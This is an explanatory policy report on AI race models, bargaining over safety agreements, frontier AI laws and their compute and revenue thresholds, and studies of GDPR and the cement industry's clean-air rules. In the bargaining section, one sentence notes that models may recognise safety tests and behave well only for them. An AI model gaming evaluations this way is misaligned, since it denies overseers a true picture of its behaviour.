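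Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares these results and remarks that heavy regulation makes life harder for start-ups. This worry is reasonable but can't be tested in the basic model, where developers differ only in how careful they are. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, come closer to testing it by giving a few developers many more competitors than the rest. Developers are then careless less often, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence the whole field through those few. This gives some support to rules that cover only a few developers, although having many competitors is different from having the best model or the highest revenue.

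### Why a state might refuse a gain

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states reject deals that would benefit them because another state would benefit more. Liberal theorists expect international institutions to help states work together. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist position that these theorists underestimate how much anarchy, the absence of a government above states, discourages cooperation. With no government to protect it, a state has to worry that a partner will use a larger gain against it later.

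A state may refuse a deal that benefits it because its partner would gain more. Let *V* be the state's own gain, *W* its partner's gain, and *k* how much the state minds falling behind. The state values the deal at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*). If it gains 3 and its partner gains 5, it refuses whenever *k* is above 1.5.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that this obstacle is serious between two parties but much weaker when there are more. If two of ten equal rivals sign that same deal, the one that gains 3 falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of the other eight. Concern about relative gains should therefore be a bigger obstacle to a deal between the United States and China than to one among many companies.

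Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face, where earlier work had assumed that states simply have different preferences. *['Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point]*

A 2024 essay by a political scientist concludes that the debate confuses cause and effect, because a state's concern about relative gains results from how threatened it is. In the formula, *k* would then be high where second place in AI means military weakness and low where it means a few months of lost sales. Better defences could lower *k*.

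The same essay points out that when two sides divide a fixed good, such as a dollar, one can gain only what the other loses. The chance of winning a race is divided in the same way, but both sides benefit from avoiding a disaster. An agreement on safety changes both each side's chance of winning and the risk of disaster.

### How uneven an agreement can be

In a hypothetical race, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the follower has a 30% chance. The risk of disaster is 20% without an agreement and 10% with one, whoever wins. Each side values only winning without a disaster.

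Without an agreement, the leader's chance of a safe win is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and the follower's is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Let *q* be the leader's chance of winning under the agreement. The leader signs if 0.9*q* is more than 56%, so *q* must be above about 62%. The follower signs if 0.9(1 − *q*) is more than 24%, so *q* must be below about 73%.

Any agreement between those limits benefits both sides, so the leader's chance need not stay at exactly 70%. Each side can give up one ninth of its chance, which is almost 8 points for the leader and just over 3 for the follower. If the leader started at 90%, the range would be 80% to about 91%, and the follower would reject a rule that lowered its chance by even two points. Rules that mainly slow the leader can therefore shift the chances further than rules that mainly slow followers before one side rejects them.

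The range narrows as the agreement does less for safety:

| Disaster risk with the agreement | Leader signs if *q* is above | Follower signs if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 62.2% | 73.3% |
| 15% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| 19% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| 20% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In general, if *r* is the chance of avoiding disaster without the agreement divided by the chance with it, the range is 1 − *r* wide. It shrinks to a single point when the agreement doesn't reduce the risk. A rule that does little for safety must therefore be almost exactly neutral for both sides to sign it. A rule could do little for safety if it relies on tests that models can recognise and behave well for.

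The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If only one side doubts the safety benefit, the range of acceptable deals narrows but doesn't close. If the follower thinks the agreement would only lower the risk from 12% to 10%, it signs below 70.7% instead of 73.3%, while the leader's minimum stays at 62.2%. If the follower sees no safety benefit, it refuses to lose any ground, but a deal is still possible because the leader will give some up. If instead the leader expects the risk to fall only from 12% to 10%, it insists on at least 68.4%, so the range is 68.4% to 73.3%.

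Disagreement about the leader's chance of winning is a bigger obstacle to a deal. If the leader puts its chance without a deal at 75% and the follower puts it at 65%, the range both would accept is only 66.7% to 68.9%, even if they agree about everything else. The range disappears once their estimates are 12.5 points apart. Sharing information about capabilities could therefore help rivals reach an agreement, even though it can make an unregulated race more dangerous.

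The range also depends on how much each side minds the other's success. The example assumes that a rival's safe win is worth nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues call an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the range widens to 51–84%. But in the extreme form of the realist objection, each side cares only about the gap between their chances of a safe win, which is 32 points without a deal. The leader then rejects any deal that narrows the gap, and the follower rejects any that widens it. Only *q* = 67.8% keeps the gap at 32 points, so the range shrinks to a single value despite the lower risk.

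### Making an agreement attractive and keeping it

Sharing the prize can make an agreement possible. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model with a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, suppose the winner gives away half and each developer values the donated part at 0.6 of what it would be worth to keep. The leader's safety then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its payoff from 0.5 to 0.64, and the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues find that developers have the most reason to join the pledge when the race is most dangerous.

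A deal that benefits both sides can still fail if either gains by cheating. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower stops pursuing the most powerful technology. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. Cash payments would work less well, because the leader could stop paying once the follower was too far behind to resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough for its threat to resume racing to matter.

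When everyday advances in AI are valuable and winning matters a great deal, this bargain may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept when the follower is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the follower refuses because it has a good chance of winning, and at three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. A rule that slows the leader could therefore make an agreement possible if it cuts the gap from three to two, or prevent one if it cuts the gap from two to one. If everyday advances are worth little, the gap only needs to be large enough, since the follower then either accepts the bargain or drops out.

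### Numbers that nobody has measured

These results depend on parameters the modellers chose. Nobody has measured the enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI or between Washington and Beijing, or the chance that a careless developer causes a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance, yet in their model, whether expensive compute helps or harms depends on how the two compare. They also checked their claims by computer at a limited number of settings and did not prove them in general.

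A model's conclusions depend as much on its structure as on the numbers put into it. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a smaller lead is more dangerous whenever the leader is taking risks, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a smaller lead can be safer. Stafford and Trager object that Han and colleagues' approach leaves out strategic choice, because it relies on a kind of natural selection to eliminate unsafe developers. Stafford and colleagues fix the speed of research, so their model cannot show the effect of a compute cap that slows research.

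The bargaining example has the same limitation. Applying its range of 62% to 73% to Anthropic's 14-day waiting period requires knowing how much a two-week delay would lower a leader's chance of winning, and none of these models estimates that.

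## What the laws say: whom thresholds and reporting duties cover

The main laws on frontier AI would hardly change any developer's chances of winning a race, because none of them requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. They mostly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious accidents. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law, and the European Union's AI Act has similar rules for general-purpose models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

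| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the strictest duties apply | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue above which they apply | No revenue test | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
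| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 |

### Two tiers in the American states

SB 53 puts light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer counts as large if its revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, so the heavier duties begin in January 2028 for a company that first passes that threshold in March 2027.

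Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with a new model. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. An employee could write this in an afternoon, so it adds almost nothing to a small developer's costs. Small frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but the statute's civil fines apply only to large developers.

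A large developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must review the framework every year, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these quarterly summaries, due even when nothing has changed, could become mere paperwork.

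An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million in compute, as well as distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the March 2026 amendments replaced the cost test and the rule on distilled models with California's language.

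Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set in which Illinois requires the audit. Because the laws share most definitions and duties, a developer can probably use largely the same framework in all three states.

The Senate's version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois from 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the text gives officials no power to reject a dangerous model. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a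 day, or $365,000 a year.

The ordinary fines are small for a leader too. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year and 0.2% for one that makes $501 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied New York's maximum of $3 million for later violations. These sums alone would not make a leader comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation.

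### The European rules

The EU's main threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is ten times lower and has no exemption for companies with little revenue. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places the threshold for lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright at 10^23 FLOP. Developers of free and open-source models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

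A follower whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, an option the leader lacks. The code of practice, a voluntary document that details the strict duties, may also favour followers. It calls for outside evaluators but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe, and the leader's newest model may have no such equivalent. However, CSIS points out that the European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, which places it under the strict duties.

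European fines could hurt a large company far more than American fines could. The maximum European fine is €1.5 billion for a developer with €50 billion in annual revenue and €15 million for one with €500 million. The maximum stays at €15 million for smaller developers, which is 75% of annual revenue for a developer with €20 million. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a small developer would probably pay much less than the maximum.

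The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### Which developers the laws reach

Outsiders cannot say exactly which models have passed 10^26 FLOP, because many leading developers don't publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates it. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By that count, the strictest duties in the state laws would apply to two companies.

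The law firm Akerman thinks that SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This is more plausible because the laws depend on the compute a developer actually used, whether or not Epoch can estimate it. Anthropic and Google probably didn't build today's leading models with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. But Akerman goes too far in calling everyone else exempt, since smaller frontier developers still have the light duties.

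A rough formula shows how some well-known models fall between the thresholds or below both:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet R1 was only 130 days behind the best proprietary models when it came out.

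Revenue thresholds leave another gap, because a laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue has only the light duties in the American states, even if it builds the strongest model in the world. The California legislature wanted the law to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the $500 million threshold also exempts small companies at the frontier from the heavier duties. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require further legislation.

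The laws mostly do not cover businesses that adapt other developers' models. California's definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the developer itself use more than 10^26 FLOP, so a company such as Fireworks could fine-tune a very large open-weight model without meeting it. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute.

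The three state laws do not exempt foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads them as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a Chinese developer with enough compute and revenue would have the same duties as Anthropic. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States, and American hosts could keep running an open-weight model they had already downloaded. The laws may therefore burden American leaders more than Chinese followers, although the burden is small.

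### What compliance costs

There is little evidence on compliance costs. Rinehart estimates that complying with the RAISE Act would cost at most about $420,000 in the first year. This estimate is among the most specific, but it is based on a draft that New York has since amended, and it counts only hours of work, not the compute for running tests.

If the estimate is right, the cost is 0.08% of revenue for a company with $501 million a year. A company that keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit would need $2.1 million in extra sales to cover it, so the jump in costs at $500 million would discourage very little growth. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be less than 1% of revenue for any company that has to meet the heavier duties.

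Rinehart's figure doesn't include the cost of the audit Illinois requires. The auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models, hold no financial interest in the developer and see all the material it reasonably needs. Few firms are likely to meet these conditions at first, which could make audits expensive. Each large developer must also pay its share of what the state spends on administering the law. If that were $3 million a year, split equally, each would pay $500,000 if there were six developers and $100,000 if there were 30.

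Leaders probably face the smallest additional cost. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they mainly have to maintain them. A large company training its first frontier model, such as a big software or retail company, must create the documents and procedures from scratch. This gives established leaders a small advantage, but such a company can easily afford the work. Start-ups with less than $500 million in annual revenue, the firms that critics of regulatory capture worry about most, avoid nearly all of it.

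### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year even if nobody amends it. The Biden administration adopted 10^26 FLOP in 2023, when no model on the market had passed it, and the states later copied the number. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3 became the first known model to exceed it in February 2025. The Center sees no strong technical basis for choosing 10^26.

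Suppose the leader's largest training run reaches 10^26 FLOP today, a follower's is a twentieth of that and an entrant's a hundredth, and all three quadruple every year. The follower passes a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 26 months and the entrant after about 40, though neither has gained on the leader. A frontier-relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run, would rise as fast as the leader's compute, so the follower and the entrant would never pass it.

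As computing gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets can reach the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. Once chips do twice as much work for the same rent, it costs $69 million. New York's original test of $100 million would then have exempted such a model. The legislature removed that test, which would have partly limited the law's spread to cheaper models. The revenue test still keeps small firms out of the strictest tier, but it is also fixed, so growing companies will pass it.

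*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that 103 to 306 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the 10^26 threshold. It also forecasts that the number of newly covered models will grow every year. If the threshold were instead a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, the median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

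Epoch similarly projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. CSIS's counts for May 2026 are far lower, at three models above 10^26 and about 15 more above 10^25. To reach even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's ranges by the end of 2028, the number above 10^26 would have to double about every eight months, and the number above 10^25 about every year.

Such growth is possible, but the low counts don't show whether the forecasts are on track, because they leave out models whose compute Epoch cannot estimate, and the developers most likely to pass the thresholds are often secretive. The forecasts are also for models rather than companies. One company can release several models in a year, so 300 covered models could come from fewer than 300 companies.

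Officials can correct the drift, more easily in the EU than in California. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the AI Act's underlying definition is already relative to the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies such policies should cover among the decisions California faces early in implementation.

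LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists three reasons for lawmakers to be wary of letting an agency change the threshold: companies may find it harder to plan, the agency may extend its powers too far, and it may lack the necessary expertise. SB 53 directs the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it. A fixed threshold makes that easy. If the threshold is relative to the frontier, a developer might start a training run above it and finish below it because a rival had trained a larger model in the meantime.

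### How capable models stay below

More efficient training has the opposite effect from drift. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP in two years could match one that takes 10^26 now. The newer model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside all three state laws. In vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, Governor Gavin Newsom warned that rules for only the largest models could create "a false sense of security".

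Over time, a fixed threshold may therefore impose duties on companies with plenty of compute that train ordinary models inefficiently, while missing strong models from efficient followers like DeepSeek. This is nearly the opposite of what the legislature intended, which was to spare companies behind the frontier.

Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a leader uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and a follower then uses 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller one on its answers. California's count includes the original training run and later changes to the same model, but it doesn't mention compute used to train a separate model whose answers served as training data. The follower's model therefore seems to count as 10^24 FLOP. A leader that distils its own large model can also keep the smaller one outside the definition, but it still has its duties for the large model.

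The same definition should also cover models made by pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its parameters less precisely. The Center for Data Innovation lists both among the ways to make a cheaper model with much of the original's ability. Both methods modify an existing model, so the compute for the original training run should still count. But a company that prunes someone else's model may not be covered, because it didn't supply that compute itself.

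New York's deleted clause would have explicitly addressed distillation. CSIS suspects that DeepSeek's success prompted the clause, and argues that developers could have avoided it by making small, powerful models in other ways. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover models that cost over $5 million in compute if the developer has also spent over $100 million on models in the past year. This moves towards regulating the company instead of the model, and would cover a model whose final training run was cheap but followed hundreds of expensive experiments.

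The state laws count the compute used to train a model, including reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training that developers use to teach models to reason), but not the compute the model later uses to answer questions. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can improve results by using more compute on each question. If two models each took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and one uses a hundred times as much compute per answer, that model may solve much harder problems, but the state laws treat the two alike.

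### Reporting compute

A frontier-relative threshold works only if someone knows the size of the largest training run, which requires compute reporting. None of the three state laws requires developers to publish the size of their training runs. Illinois's Senate text requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, so being listed would suggest to a company's rivals that it has begun training above 10^26 FLOP. In Europe, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will, and their technical documentation must state the compute used for training. Officials can see this documentation on request, but competitors have no right to it.

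Counting compute should cost very little, because a developer already records how many chips it uses and for how long in order to schedule and pay for them. Agreeing on which experiments count as part of a training run takes more work, but the only added expense is staff time. Even for a follower, this would be much less of a burden than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The information in a report could matter more than the cost of reporting. If a leader publishes that it used 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and a rival guesses from the model's speed that it uses 500 billion parameters for each token, the formula above implies about 33 trillion tokens of training text. The rival would learn something about how the leader balances model size against training data, without running the experiments itself.

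Reports about planned training reveal still more. A competitor that knows the size of the run, the cluster and the starting date can predict when the model will be ready, and time its own release or fundraising to match. For example, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The leader loses most from this kind of disclosure, because followers can learn more from its plans than it can learn from theirs.

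Confidential reports to a government would avoid most of this, unless they leaked. Publishing industry-wide totals, or waiting a year to publish figures, would also reveal less. But rivals would then not learn how far apart they are, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that not knowing this can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

The United States briefly had a confidential reporting system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies had to report their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the leading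 AI chips of the time, had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a few weeks before the release of Grok 3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The reporting duty also covered models still in training, but the order was in force too briefly to leave a public record of whether reporting slowed anyone down or gave rivals useful information.

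## Statistical studies: small firms and entrants after data and pollution rules

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on the market. Economists have had longer to study older rules, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American clean-air rules of 1990. Several studies found that fewer firms entered or that large ones gained market share, but some of these effects faded within months. Every such study has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, which is difficult when the rule covers almost everyone.

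GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what firms may do with personal data, and its fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. It applies to firms anywhere that handle EU residents' data.

### Websites and their suppliers

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned about 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018 to see which vendors each one used. A week after GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

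Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give an index of 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

| Vendors | Just before GDPR | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
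| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

The first row shows concentration rising 17%, but from a very low level, because it treats vendors of different services as one market. The rise of 239 points in audience measurement is more serious. American regulators at the time called any market above 2,500 highly concentrated, and looked closely at mergers that added 100 points or more. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6%.

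By the end of 2018, concentration had returned to its old level everywhere except in advertising and a few small categories. This doesn't prove that the effect was temporary, because websites' use of vendors had grown by 6% in the year before GDPR and might have kept growing without it. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline. They therefore put most weight on the first week, since three quarters of the drop in vendor use came within about two days of the deadline. Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had time to learn that they could bring vendors back safely.

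Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Websites with audiences outside the EU also used fewer vendors, although GDPR did not bind them, so they make a poor comparison group.

But GDPR also created a large market for software that asks website visitors for consent, and new firms did well in it. According to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), before the law Iubenda served more than 40% of the websites in GDPR countries that used such software. Newcomers such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly overtook it.

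*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no visible change in the distribution of trackers in mobile apps. Trackers are pieces of code that send other companies data on what users do. The paper suggests that some small tracking firms compete successfully with the market leaders because the public and regulators watch them less closely. The entrant in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model has a similar advantage, since it competes by meeting a laxer safety standard.

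### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimate of harm. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47%. The paper estimates that, in the long run, the lower rate of entry would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

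This estimate is so high because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so GDPR also discouraged apps that would have become popular. In a survey of 650 German developers still in business, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed.

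Computer scientists at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first major clean-up in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring. Europe also supplied less than 18% of the revenue from Google's store, which makes it less likely that a European law drove out a third of the apps.

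The objection is strong for the apps that left but weaker for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps per quarter also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. But the decline began on both platforms before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating GDPR, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the market may have matured. Since GDPR covers apps from any country that handle Europeans' data, there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to use as a comparison.

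The number of apps in Google's store later recovered to more than three million, but that didn't bring back the apps developers would have launched in the meantime.

### Investment in new technology companies

Studies of venture capital have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared the change in European deals after May 2018 with the change in American deals over the same months. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the effect of GDPR. The first estimate, from data ending in September 2018, was 17.6% fewer deals a week in Europe. Jia, Jin and Wagman later used data from 2014 to 2019 and found 26.1% fewer deals a month.

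Young firms lost more than average. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports a fall of 30.3% for firms up to three years old and about 31% for firms that rely heavily on data. The effect was largest in the first six months and partly persisted over the next six. Deals by foreign investors fell by 22%, compared with 12% for investors from the firm's own country.

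The American comparison may exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved deals from Europe to the United States. For example, if each would have had 100 deals and investors moved ten, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. European deals would then be 18% below the American number, although Europe had lost only 10%. But American firms with European customers also had to comply with GDPR, which would make the estimate too small.

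*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) adds a second comparison, between industries that use a lot of personal data and industries that use less. This helps to rule out events that affected all European start-ups alike as the cause. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the others. This is good evidence that GDPR discouraged some investment, but the data again end in 2019, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

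Jia and colleagues compare data protection across countries to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may do best with lax rules even if all would be better off with strict ones. A country that regulates alone may lose investment to the others, much as Sacks fears the United States would lose ground to China. However, Jia and colleagues caution against applying their figures to other laws, since jurisdictions choose different rules and enforce them differently.

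### The cost of entering the cement industry

The clearest case of a rule that helped incumbents comes from the American cement industry. Cement is expensive to transport, so plants compete mainly with their neighbours, and a typical regional market has only about four firms. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required large polluters to obtain operating permits. New plants also had to pass an environmental certification that existing plants did not need. Industry sources thought this would add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new plant.

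In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) used two decades of data on cement plants to estimate how the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments changed the cost of entry. Firms entered regional markets 15 times in the decade before the amendments and four times in the years after. Ryan inferred the cost of entry from the conditions under which firms did and did not enter, and estimated that the average rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million. The costs of running and expanding existing plants did not change significantly.

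Ryan then simulated a market that starts with two firms and has room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the market has four competitors 40% less of the time, and prices are about 2% higher. The larger incumbent's profits rise by $33 million, or 6%, which is more than the permit costs it. Hviid and Olczak's theory allows for such a gain when a rule keeps competitors out. The advantage goes to firms already in the market. When the simulated market starts empty, firms' total profits fall because they all have to pay the higher entry cost.

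Ryan estimates that consumers and producers lost at least $810 million in total, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. The loss comes from a lasting change in the cost of entry, so unlike the GDPR effects, it should not fade.

The evidence has weaknesses. Ryan compared the industry before and after 1990, had no similar industry outside the rule as a comparison, and estimated the entry cost under the rule from only four entries. The incumbent's estimated gain of $33 million has a standard error of $19 million, so the true gain could be close to zero. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $41 million, is four to eight times what industry sources expected certification to add. Delay and legal risk may have added hidden costs, or something else that changed after 1990 may have discouraged newcomers.

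### Compliance costs across the whole economy

In the United States, the smallest firms seem to spend the smallest share of their money on compliance, though they would spend the largest share if only fixed costs mattered. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, rated more than 19,000 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. They combined these ratings with data on jobs and wages at 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to find how much of each firm's wage bill went on compliance. The average was 1.34% by their narrowest definition and 3.33% by their broadest, which includes taxes.

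The share of wages spent on compliance is highest for firms with about 500 employees. Their share is 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages, firms with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The pattern remains when Trebbi and colleagues compare firms in the same industry or state, and when they follow the same firm as it grows. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the initial rise in the share to exemptions for small firms, and the later fall to specialised compliance staff, whom large firms can use more efficiently. They found no evidence that regulators enforce the rules less strictly against small firms.

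This method is less informative about entrants because it measures only the wages that existing firms pay. It misses firms that never started and doesn't separately count the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. It also leaves out spending on outside lawyers, though industry surveys suggest that outside advisers account for less than 9% of compliance costs.

Exemptions also have economic costs. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and firms bunch just below that number. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how much firms would pay to avoid these laws, comparing firms just below the threshold with those above it. It estimates that the laws act like a 2.3% tax on labour. Small firms gain most, since they escape the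 tax while larger competitors pay it, and workers lose most. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of national income assuming French wages are slow to fall, but 1.3% assuming they adjust freely.

In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested whether federal regulation explains the decades-long fall in the rate of new business formation across the American economy. They used software to count the restrictions in federal regulations that apply to each industry. If regulation had caused the decline, the start-up rate should have fallen most in the industries where restrictions were most numerous or grew fastest. They found little or no such relationship.

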